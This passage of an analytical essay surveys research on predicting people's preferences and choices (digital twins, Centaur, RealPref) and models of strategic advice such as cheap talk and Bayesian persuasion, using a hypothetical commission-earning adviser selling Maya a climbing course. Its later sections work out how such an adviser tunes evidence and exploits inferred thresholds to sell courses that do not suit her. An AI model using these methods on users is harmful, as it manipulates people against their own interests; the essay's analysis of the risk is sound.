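Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) argue that it underlies many other predictions, since people who ask whether they will marry or have children often want to know how happy they will be. People make systematic mistakes in these forecasts. According to Time's summary of the research, they overestimate how happy they will be after winning a prize, starting a romance or taking revenge, and how much setbacks such as missing a promotion will affect them.

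*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) looks for a better way to predict enjoyment than imagining the experience. In the first of its two experiments, as described in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female undergraduates each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Some had the man's photograph and a profile he had written. Others had only another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then received the information she had missed, so all of them had both kinds before the date.

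The women who relied on a stranger's report made more accurate forecasts. The analysis covers 25 women, presumably because the first to meet each man had no earlier report to read. In the second experiment, 88 undergraduates predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer, and another student's reaction was again a better guide than information about the event. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that relying on another person's reaction raised the chance of an accurate forecast by 30 to 60 percent.

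Discover's *In terms of enjoyment, other people know you better than you do* reports that 84% of the women in the dating experiment wrongly believed that information about the man would give them the better forecast for a future date. The independent judges whom Gilbert and colleagues consulted made the same mistake. Yeomans and colleagues found that people were similarly averse to relying on the joke recommender, although it was more accurate.

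These are small experiments on students, about events that lasted minutes. A photograph and a profile also describe a date poorly, and a fuller description might have led to better predictions. Still, the result makes sense if the differences between the men mattered more than the differences between the women's tastes. A stranger's report then gives a rough estimate of m + c(j), and the stranger has already noticed things that are hard to imagine in advance, such as a long silence.

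A stranger's report is a poor guide when tastes differ widely. Suppose Maya asks someone with x = −1.5 about the climbing course. He truthfully rates it 8, so she books it, but her own enjoyment is only 5. The adviser can do better than the experiment did by passing on reports from customers whose x is close to hers. It can also deliberately mislead her by showing her the enthusiastic climber's truthful report.

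So even without understanding Maya, a system can predict better than she can how much she would enjoy something, at least when she hasn't tried it and people like her have.

### What people reveal in conversation

An adviser built on a language model can also use what Maya writes. She may say that she hates heights, or joke that the second rung of a ladder is high enough for her. The model has to connect the remark with a question she asks weeks later and infer from it whether she would enjoy activities she has never mentioned.

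Language models have some skill at the last of these steps. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes work by Schoenegger and colleagues on predicting correlations between answers to personality questions, such as whether people who enjoy parties also tend to take risks. The leading models predicted these correlations better than most of the people tested, including most individual academic experts. Someone who knows such correlations can infer a good deal about a stranger from a few remarks, although a correlation across a population may not hold for Maya.

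Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested the whole process with a benchmark, RealPref. They had a language model invent 100 users with 13 preferences each. Ten of these come up in the user's conversations, and the other three follow from those ten. For example, someone who wants natural, cruelty-free cosmetics may well want natural cleaning products too. The users express each of the ten in four ways: they state it outright, mention it in the middle of another topic, imply it through tone or metaphor, or let it emerge from experiences they describe over several conversations.

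The researchers then mixed in unrelated conversation, producing histories of about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At the end, they asked seven language models a question whose answer should have taken the preference into account. Another language model scored the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 on whether they showed awareness of the preference, fitted it and were useful.

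Scores fell as users became less explicit and as histories grew longer. For histories of the same length, scores were lower when the unrelated conversation came last, which put more distance between the user's remark and the question. The models also did worse on preferences that users never expressed.

Models did well on multiple-choice questions, but Guo and colleagues suspected that the models were picking the option that looked different from the rest. If a user dislikes seafood, for example, three of the four restaurants may serve it, which makes the fourth stand out. When the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user, scores fell closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

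Adding one sentence that reminded the models to consider the user's past preferences fixed some of the failures. With the reminder, five of the seven models scored higher on unexpressed preferences than they had on expressed ones without it. Those models could evidently make the inference but often didn't make it unprompted, so a low score on such a test is weaker evidence of what a system could infer than it first appears. Six of the seven models also date from 2025 or earlier.

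More information about a person doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues started with long profiles summarising everything known about a user and had a language model rewrite them for each kind of task. In one of their examples, a woman's old college injury was relevant to her question, but an irrelevant remark about her "community-oriented approach" led the model to give her a worse answer. Across 39 combinations of task and model, the rewritten profiles kept 22.8% of the original text on average. Scores improved in 33 of the combinations, and the average gain was 3.82 points.

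RealPref can't measure enjoyment because its users are fictional and never try what the assistant recommends. The assistant passes if its recommendation fits a preference in the user's description. An assistant could correctly note that Maya likes trying new things and still not know whether she would enjoy the climbing wall.

### General models of human choice

Another approach is to learn how people in general make decisions. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, trained small networks on records of two laboratory games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a gambling task with four decks of cards. The networks predicted players' moves better than the earlier methods they were compared with, but each could predict moves only in the game it was trained on.

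Three years later, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a single model for any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. During this training, they adjusted the model based only on how well it predicted the participants' choices, not the instructions.

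Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of Centaur's training data, then had Centaur predict each of their choices from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They scored it by the average of −log p, where p is the probability Centaur gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%.

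Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments. It also worked on some variations that were not in its training data. Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and when other researchers' participants did the same task with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61, where lower is better.

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still simulate their behaviour over time poorly. If Maya nearly always repeats what she did the weekend before, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right most weeks. But if it simulated a year of her weekends, starting with a Saturday walk, it would have her walking every Saturday and miss the week in May when she got bored and stopped.

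Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found signs of this problem in Centaur. In one task, the first of two options pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the two rates swap without warning. People notice and switch. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting individual choices, which in this test came from a simple learning model, not from people. But when Centaur played the game itself, it reacted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept picking the first option to the end.

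A second task did use human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people (an average of 54.12 against 52.78) and explored to a similar extent. The two groups looked at different statistics, so both reports may be accurate, but they leave Centaur's long-run behaviour in doubt.

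*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more positive about Centaur's simulated choices. The researchers used them to discover theories of decision-making that also held for people. They suggest this may have worked because the task was close to ones in Centaur's training data, participants got no feedback, and no choice depended on an earlier one. Maya, by contrast, gets feedback from every weekend outing, and what she does in one month affects what she wants in the next.

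Larger models would help with some of this. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Size hardly mattered for predicting new participants in experiments that were in the training data. With suitable training settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Their eight most comparable models all scored between 0.509 and 0.537, so they may have reached a limit on how predictable these choices are. Oh and Gobet add that the training method may have caused the limit instead.

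On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same eight models' results ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models made clearly better predictions. An adviser would need to predict well in such unfamiliar situations to anticipate how Maya would respond to a message that nobody has sent her.

Oh and Gobet also checked whether the models were merely continuing patterns in a person's past choices. They replaced what participants saw, and the feedback they got, with meaningless placeholders. This removed 75.7% of the models' gain from training and left them doing worse than chance, so the models had been using the content of the tasks.

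None of these models predicts enjoyment. Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. This objection matters a good deal for psychology, but less for an adviser selling climbing courses, because it could still use Centaur as its response model.

### Digital twins

Centaur learns mostly from people other than the one it is predicting. A *digital twin* is a language model that is given detailed information about one real person and answers questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a public dataset for building such twins, with answers from more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions each. On questions held back for testing, the twins were 71.72% accurate. People do not always give the same answer when asked a question twice, and the twins were 87.67% as accurate as people's own earlier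 answers were at predicting their later ones.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether the twins captured most of what made each person different. They invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as how willing they were to share a particular article. To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that says 6 when the person says 5 scores 0.83.

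The twins scored 0.748 on average. A language model given only people's demographic details, such as age, education and political party, scored 0.746, and the difference was not statistically significant. A model given no personal information scored 0.734, while random answers scored 0.629. The model without personal information therefore achieved nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers.

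This can happen because most people give similar answers to many questions. If everybody rates the walk between 6 and 8, predicting 7 for everyone is never far off, but it doesn't show who would like the walk most. Correlation across people measures how well the predictions track these differences. For the twins it averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version and 0.080 for the version with no personal information. The 500 answers therefore helped the system tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them.

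*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives the same warning about personality tests. Language models predicted people's scores from texts those people had written, and in many cases the predictions stayed near the population average. The evidence that a model could predict individuals' scores was most convincing for GPT-4, though its ability was limited.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports results more favourable to twins. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. In a revised version of the study,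 Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a current frontier model, to simulate each person.

The table gives their results for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and for the games. Accuracy on the survey is the share of answers the method predicted exactly. Error in the games is the average gap between predicted and actual choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

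| Basis of the prediction | Survey accuracy | Error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Commonest answer (survey) or average choice (games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Interview and surveys, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

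With interviews and earlier answers, the simulation's accuracy on the survey was about two-thirds of the way from that of guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Park and colleagues also tested whether this accuracy came from information specific to the individual. When they gave the model only demographic details, its answers matched those of a generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person's 61%. When they gave it the interview and surveys, its answers matched the generic ones 64% of the time and the person's 73%.

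The 500 answers may have added so little for Peng and colleagues because their participants faced new kinds of material, whereas the General Social Survey asks about work, religion and politics, which people naturally bring up when they tell their life story. Even after removing duplicate questions, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answer about one survey question in ten and offer a basis for inferring about four in ten more. The two studies also used different language models and measures, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. On the available evidence, twins predict a person's attitudes well when they are given what she has said about related subjects, but they predict her reaction to something unfamiliar much less well.

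The twins were less accurate at predicting people's choices in the games. Interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions, which were no better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. The model trained on other participants had smaller errors, but only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. The other simulations stayed closer than real people do to the choice that earns the most money. Some of that difference comes from people's generosity rather than their mistakes. The twins missed how people depart from self-interest when money is at stake, which would be especially useful for a seller to know.

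Maya's adviser has two years of her bookings and opened messages, not a two-hour interview. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that published research lacks twins built from the kind of data that companies already collect, for instance through loyalty programmes. Park and colleagues found that simulations can perform well with little information, since theirs still reached 67.1% on the survey after they deleted 80% of each interview. But the remaining fifth still consisted of people describing themselves, which may reveal things that Maya's bookings don't.

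### Limits on any forecast

Even an adviser with a perfect picture of Maya would make some errors, because people answer the same question differently on different days. In Park and colleagues' study, participants repeated only 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. Some may have changed their minds or been unsure all along.

A model can exceed that figure, though. Suppose Maya has an 80% chance of saying yes on any given day if asked whether she likes large groups. Her answers on two different days agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. The model predicts her next answer better than her last answer does because her last answer was partly random.

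The same reasoning applies to ratings on a scale. In Park and colleagues' survey, two sets of answers from the same people to the graded questions correlated at 0.76. If the differences between the two sets are pure noise, a perfect forecast of each person's stable attitude would correlate with a single answer at √0.76, or about 0.87. The simulations with interviews and surveys reached 0.64, so forecasts could still improve considerably before reaching the limit set by noise.

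A second difficulty is that there may be no stable attitude to predict. Gârbacea (2026) stresses in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that what one person wants from an assistant varies with the task, how much she knows about it, and how rushed or stressed she is. In principle, an adviser can handle these changes by including the circumstances in its model. Maya may prefer company when she is rested and an empty house after a hard week, and both preferences can be stable.

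Preferences that form only when someone asks are harder to predict. If Maya has never thought about climbing, she may have no view of it until the adviser asks. She might say yes if asked whether she wants an adventure, but no if asked whether she wants to spend £200 on ropes and a cold hall. She placed no single value on the course beforehand that the adviser could have predicted correctly or incorrectly.

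This limits a preference model much more than a response model. If the wording of a question determines Maya's answer, a system with data on how thousands of people responded to different wordings may predict her answer to each one. It can then choose the wording that produces a particular answer. The less settled her preferences are, the more her answer can depend on an adviser's wording.

Experience changes tastes as well. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* reports that moderate exposure to a style of art makes people like it more, but too much makes them tire of it. Knight, one of the researchers, worries that an algorithm that gets better at predicting what people want today may keep them from finding things they would have learned to love.

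Maya's first day on a climbing wall might be worth 3 to her and her tenth 9. An adviser that correctly predicted the 3 and acted on it would never send her. An adviser that looked further ahead might make the opposite mistake, because it could justify almost any activity by saying that she will come to like it. Other customers' ratings can help here too, if the adviser knows how many people grew fond of climbing and how many gave up, but those who gave up early may leave no later ratings.

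The last difficulty is what the system learns to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) use the term "inversion problem" for inferring a mental state, such as satisfaction, from behaviour. In their example of a smart pantry, the maker wants the owner to enjoy it in the long run, so that she will buy another or tell her friends. Her choices from the shelves each evening measure something different.

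Matrix factorisation works just as well on clicks as on ratings. The designer only has to replace each rating with a 1 if the person clicked and a 0 if she didn't. Clicks are also far easier to collect.

Suppose Maya books the labelled climbing course six times in ten when the adviser recommends it, books the walk five times in ten when the adviser recommends that, and otherwise stays at home. A system that predicts bookings perfectly will recommend the course, and her weekends will be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 on average. If it recommended the walk, they would be worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. Improving the booking forecast can't close that gap, because the forecast is already perfect.

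## Choosing advice that serves the adviser when the listener is rational

An adviser that works for its own gain compares the messages it could send and picks the one that earns the most on average. For each message m it works out

Σ P(a | m, person) × V(a),

where the sum runs over every action a the person might take, P(a | m, person) is the probability that she takes it after reading m, and V(a) is what the adviser earns if she does.

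Suppose an adviser earns £20 if Maya books a climbing course and £10 if she books a kayaking course. After a message praising the climbing school, she would book climbing with probability 0.3 and kayaking with probability 0.1, so the adviser would expect to earn 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = £7. After a message comparing the two courses, the probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.4, and the expected earnings would be £8. The adviser therefore sends the comparison.

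Everything the adviser has inferred about Maya enters the sum through P(a | m, person), which it can estimate with the help of either a response model or a preference model. Her enjoyment doesn't appear in the sum. An adviser trying to help her would replace V(a) with her own value, R(a).

Now suppose Maya has no biases. She ignores labels, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and books whatever has the highest expected value to her. A message can then influence her only by changing what she believes about her options. She also considers why the adviser sent it. If the adviser would have praised the course whether or not it suited her, she learns nothing from the praise. The effect of a message therefore depends on the adviser's rule for choosing messages, including what it would have said if the facts had been different.

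### Advice that nobody can check

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. To apply it to Maya, let θ be the share of her free weekends that she should spend climbing. The adviser knows θ, while Maya knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She chooses a share a, and her loss is (θ − a)². The adviser would like her to climb a little more than suits her, so its loss is (θ + b − a)². Both of them know that b is 0.1. (Economists call b the adviser's bias, but it is a difference in aims and not an error of judgement.)

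The adviser can't credibly report θ exactly. If Maya believed every number, the adviser would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would add 0.2.

A vaguer report can work. Suppose the adviser says only whether θ is below or above some cut-off x, and Maya picks the middle of the range, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. When θ is exactly x, the adviser must like both of her responses equally, or it would misreport values close to x. The share it wants, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

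x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. Maya climbs on 15% of her weekends if she hears "below 0.3" and on 65% if she hears "above 0.3". When θ is 0.3, the adviser wants 40%, which is equally far from both. It prefers 15% for any lower θ and 65% for any higher θ, so it has no reason to misreport.

The adviser can't credibly say anything more precise. In the MIT lecture slides *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) derives an equation for the cut-offs which implies that each range must be 4b longer than the one before. With b = 0.1, three ranges would need lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which don't fit between 0 and 1. When b is 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit, and the adviser can convey nothing.

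Maya's suspicion keeps her from climbing more than suits her on average, but it also means she gets less information. Her expected loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two-part report. If she let the adviser choose her weekends, it would choose 0.1 too much climbing and she would lose about 0.01. With a conflict this small, she loses more by being suspicious than she would by letting the adviser choose. If the conflict, b, were large enough, she would do better to ignore the adviser than to let it choose.

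The adviser also loses. Its expected loss is 0.041 under the two-part report, but would be 0.01 if it could prove θ to her, so it would benefit from a way to make her believe it.

An adviser that earns a commission on only one course finds it even harder to influence a rational listener. It wants a sale whatever θ is, so if one message sold more than the others, it would always send that one. As Wolitzky notes, cheap talk conveys nothing when the sender always wants the listener to take the same action.

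The result changes if the adviser sells two things and earns the same from either. In Wolitzky's example, a buyer can buy at most one of two goods. The value of each good to her, and the value of buying neither, are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without advice, she buys with probability 1/2. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better for her, and if it tells her, she buys with probability 2/3. An adviser paid equally for climbing and kayaking could therefore tell Maya honestly which would suit her better, though not whether she should stay at home. Wolitzky cautions that this kind of result may be fragile, because a seller with a small private reason to prefer one sale might base its message on that instead.

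### Advice under a rule fixed in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced a model in which the adviser can make itself believed by committing to a rule for producing and reporting evidence before it knows what the evidence will show. The listener knows the rule and knows that the adviser chose it for its own benefit.

Suppose the course is worth 10 to Maya if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't. She and the adviser both start with a probability of 0.3 that it suits her. Her other option is a quiet Saturday worth 5. She buys the course if 10 times the probability that it suits her is at least 5, so her threshold, t, is 0.5. If her other option is instead a walk with friends worth 7.5, t is 0.75. The threshold depends on her preferences, so an adviser that knew how much she valued her alternatives could work it out.

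The adviser offers her a questionnaire, designed so that she always passes if the course suits her, and promises to report the result honestly. If she passed only when the course suited her, she would buy with probability 0.3. But the adviser can make the questionnaire easier, so that she also passes in 3/7 of the cases where the course doesn't suit her. She then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The course suits her in half of those cases, so a pass raises her belief that it suits her to 0.5. With t = 0.5 she is indifferent between buying and staying at home, and the model assumes that she buys.

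No rule can sell more. Averaged over everything the adviser might report, Maya's belief must equal the 0.3 she started with, because Bayes' rule doesn't let evidence raise it on average. She buys only when her belief is at least t, so the probability of a sale times t can't exceed 0.3. The most the adviser can achieve is therefore 0.3/t, which is 0.6 for t = 0.5 and 0.4 for t = 0.75. (If t were below 0.3, she would buy without any advice, and the adviser would do best to keep quiet.)

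Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers in an example about a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts a defendant when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing which tests to run and reporting every result honestly, the prosecutor gets convictions in 60% of cases.

Maya gains nothing from the questionnaire. If she fails, she stays at home, which is worth 5, and if she passes, she buys a course worth 5 on average. A questionnaire that only suitable customers passed would have given her an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. The easier questionnaire leaves her 1.5 worse off than the best advice would, although the adviser told her nothing false.

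A similar rule appears in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of product trials. The firm's best trial divides customers into those who are sure the product isn't for them and those who are just positive enough to buy. In the model, this trial lets the firm take all the benefit that customers could have got from the information. Their example is a car salesman who tells some people not to buy a certain car, which makes him more credible to everyone else.

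In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener is better informed when her aims are closer to the adviser's. Here the opposite can happen. If Maya is easier to sell to, she gets a less informative questionnaire, because a weaker recommendation is enough to persuade her.

### What it is worth to know Maya's threshold

Suppose the adviser doesn't know whether Maya's threshold is 0.5 or 0.75 and thinks both equally likely. With the easy questionnaire, she passes with probability 0.6 but buys only if her threshold is 0.5, so the chance of a sale is 0.3. With a harder questionnaire, which she passes in only 1/7 of the cases where the course doesn't suit her, she passes with probability 0.4. A pass raises her belief that the course suits her to 0.75, so she buys at either threshold. The chance of a sale is therefore 0.4, and no mixture of the two questionnaires does better.

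If the adviser knows the customer's threshold t, it sells with probability 0.6 when the threshold is low and 0.4 when it is high, an average of 0.5. Knowing the threshold therefore adds an average of 0.1 sales per customer. The table shows who is worse off as a result.

| The adviser's rule | Chance of a sale, t = 0.5 | Chance of a sale, t = 0.75 | Worth to Maya, t = 0.5 | Worth to Maya, t = 0.75 |
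|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Reveals everything | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 8.25 |
| One rule, t unknown | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Rule fitted to a known t | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 7.5 |

If Maya is hard to persuade, she is no worse off when the adviser knows her threshold, but if she is easy to persuade, she loses 1, her entire gain from the advice. When the adviser didn't know her threshold, it had to offer evidence strong enough for someone harder to persuade, and she benefited from that. Once it knows her threshold, it sells her the course in another 20% of cases. The course doesn't suit her in any of them, and she loses 5 each time. By the definition in the first section, both rules can produce exploitative advice if the adviser inferred the possible thresholds from her records, but she loses more under the fitted rule because the adviser has learned more.

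Knowing a customer's threshold is worth more to the adviser when thresholds vary more. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that a customer buys equals the probability she gives to the course suiting her. Those probabilities average 0.3 under any rule, so on average 30% of customers buy. An adviser that doesn't know the thresholds therefore gains nothing by withholding information, while one that knew each customer's threshold would sell to about 66% of them.

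Real courses can suit people to different degrees. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) analyses this case for a listener who either acts or doesn't. If the adviser knows the lowest expected quality she will act on, it recommends every course above a cutoff, which it sets as low as it can while she still follows the recommendation. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and Maya buys only if she expects at least 0.75. The adviser recommends the top half, whose average is 0.75, and sells with probability 0.5. If it told her the exact quality, it would sell with probability 0.25.

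When the adviser doesn't know the threshold of a customer like Maya, its best rule is often to state the exact quality of poor courses and say only that the others are above a certain level. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that such a rule is optimal if thresholds follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the bell curve, however much weight the adviser gives to the listener's welfare. The adviser would reveal more if customers became harder to please or if its interests moved closer to theirs.

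The adviser doesn't need to know t exactly. If it aimed at 0.5 and t was 0.51, a pass would leave Maya just short of buying, and the adviser would sell nothing. But aiming at 0.51 from the start lowers its sales only from 0.6 to about 0.59. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) proves that very small uncertainty about the listener's preferences almost always has only a small effect on what the sender can gain.

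Their exception involves a job candidate who may be offered a short or a long contract. The recruiter values the two almost equally if the candidate is qualified and prefers to reject her if she isn't. Her payoff is 1 from a long contract and 0.1 from a short one. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent between the contracts and breaks the tie in her favour, revealing everything gives her an expected payoff of 0.5. If he even slightly prefers the short contract, no evidence will get her a long one, and her expected payoff is below 0.1.

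An adviser may also not know how likely each threshold is. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) considers an adviser who knows only the average threshold and the possible range, and chooses the rule that does best in the worst case. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) studies an adviser who instead tries to limit how far it falls short of what it could have achieved with full knowledge.

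In Maya's case, the second kind of adviser would use three grades of advice. It would give her a strong recommendation with probability 0.27, which raises her belief to 0.75, and a weak one with probability 0.2, which raises it to 0.5. Otherwise it would tell her not to buy. Its chance of a sale would be 0.47 at the low threshold and 0.27 at the high one, each 0.13 below the best possible. Using only the harder questionnaire could leave the chance of a sale 0.2 below the best possible.

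### Asking Maya, or watching her

Asking Maya would be the simplest way to learn her threshold, but it won't work if she knows how the adviser will use her answer. She should then say 0.75 whatever her true threshold is, because that gets her the harder and more informative questionnaire.

The adviser could try to get Maya to reveal her threshold by offering two questionnaires and letting her choose. To make the easier one attractive to a Maya with a threshold of 0.5, it has to make the other less attractive to her by selling less often to a Maya with a threshold of 0.75. In this example, each sale it gives up at the high threshold allows only half a sale more at the low one, so the offer doesn't increase total sales. Kolotilin and colleagues prove more generally that when the listener has two options and her payoff is linear in the unknown quality, an adviser that asks for her threshold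 can't do better than one that gives everybody the same evidence. The result fails when she has more than two options, so an adviser selling several courses might gain something by asking.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is therefore useful to a self-interested adviser because it can reveal what a rational person has good reason to conceal. In the example, the whole gain of 0.1 comes from information that Maya would not have given honestly if asked.

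The adviser could learn Maya's threshold from a single observation. If it gives her the easy questionnaire and she passes, buying rules out a threshold of 0.75 and declining rules out 0.5. But Maya can exploit this if she thinks ahead. At a threshold of 0.5, passing the easy questionnaire leaves her indifferent, so she loses nothing by declining. The adviser would then treat her as hard to persuade, and its advice would be worth 1 more to her on every later course. She would have to realise that the adviser learns from her refusals, though, and her first two years of bookings may already have revealed her threshold.

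What Maya hears from other people also affects her response. Suppose that after passing the easy questionnaire she can ring a friend who climbs. He warns her off half of the courses that wouldn't suit her and none of those that would. With t = 0.5, sales fall from 0.6 to 0.45, and her expected value rises from 5 to 5.75.

If the adviser knows about the friend, it can cancel that gain. It makes the questionnaire so easy that Maya passes in 6/7 of the cases where the course doesn't suit her. A pass then raises her belief that the course suits her only to 1/3, but a pass followed by the friend's approval raises it to 0.5. Sales return to 0.6 and Maya's expected value falls to 5.

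This depends on the adviser knowing how reliable the friend is. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) examines the harder problem of a sender that doesn't know what the listener's other sources reveal. The sender meets the listener over many rounds and sees only what she does after each message. Maya's adviser is in much the same position, since it can see that she passed a questionnaire and didn't book, but not whether her friend or the price put her off. Several advisers with different interests would complicate its problem further.

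### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the adviser keeps to its rule. If Maya fails the questionnaire, the adviser would rather tell her she passed. If she can't check the result, she should expect the adviser to report a pass every time and should ignore the report, as in the cheap-talk model with one course. With t = 0.5, the adviser's sales then drop from 0.6 to zero while Maya's expected value stays at 5, so commitment benefits only the adviser.

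Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic in several settings. American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, researchers must register medical trials in advance if they want major journals to consider the results, and customers who try software see how it performs. They also show that the outcome is the same even if the adviser can conceal results, as long as Maya knows which test it ran and can verify whatever it reports, because she can then treat silence as bad news.

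Silence is harder to interpret if the adviser might really have no evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) allows for a small probability that the sender has run no experiment. In Maya's case, if she bought after hearing "I have no evidence about this one", the adviser would say it after every bad result, so she must not buy. She will therefore sometimes miss a suitable course, which never happens under the adviser's ideal rule. The adviser can no longer reach 0.6, even when it nearly always has evidence.

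Reputation might act as a kind of commitment for an AI adviser that applies one rule to thousands of customers, if reviewers published how often its recommendations turned out well. Fitting the rule to each customer would weaken that commitment. Suppose customers are split evenly between the two thresholds and the adviser knows each customer's. Overall, 60% of its recommendations would suit the customer. If Maya had a threshold of 0.75 and knew only that figure, she would stop buying, even though 75% of the recommendations to people like her were good. The adviser would have to convince her that it applied a different rule to her, which is difficult to verify from outside.

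The models also assume that the listener knows what the adviser wants. Suppose Maya doesn't know about the commission and takes every recommendation as an honest judgement that the course suits her. The adviser would then recommend it every time, she would always buy, and her expected value would be 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is 2 less than if she had stayed at home. A listener can end up worse off on average than she would be without advice if she is mistaken about the adviser's rule, but not if she understands it, because she can always ignore the advice.

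Partial suspicion may not be enough either. Let Maya believe that a fraction h of advisers recommend the course only when it suits the customer and that the rest always recommend it. A recommendation raises her belief to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − h)).

With t = 0.5 she buys as long as h is at least 4/7 (about 57%). With t = 0.75 she buys only if at least 86% of advisers are honest. If she is right about the fraction, following recommendations does her no harm on average across all advisers, but the customers of the dishonest ones still lose. An adviser that wanted to exploit her would therefore need to estimate how far she trusts advisers as well as what she values.

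The remaining assumption is that Maya is Bayesian, meaning that she starts with sensible probabilities, knows how easy the questionnaire is, and combines the two correctly. Real people often don't, and an adviser can use their biases in ways that these models exclude. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if real-world persuasion systematically harms listeners, limited rationality may be the reason.

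Even a flawless reasoner can only reason about possibilities she has thought of. In the LessWrong discussion *Bayesian persuasion*, where an economist proposed the model as a way to think about persuasive AI, one commenter objected that defining the set of possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases. A listener's caution therefore protects her less when the adviser knows more that she has never thought of. Maya can treat the adviser's silence about the journey as a bad sign only if it has occurred to her that the journey might be long. If the school also closes its outdoor wall from October to March and she has never heard of a school doing that, she won't notice that the adviser left it out.

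## Exploiting errors of judgement instead of satisfying preferences

The perfectly rational Maya ignores labels, but the original Maya books the climbing course when it is labelled "two places left". An adviser that aims to earn its commission can therefore either find a course she would enjoy or put the label on one she wouldn't. Gorman and Armstrong used their simulated video recommender to support their view that knowing people's biases is more dangerous than knowing their preferences.

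### The simulated video recommender

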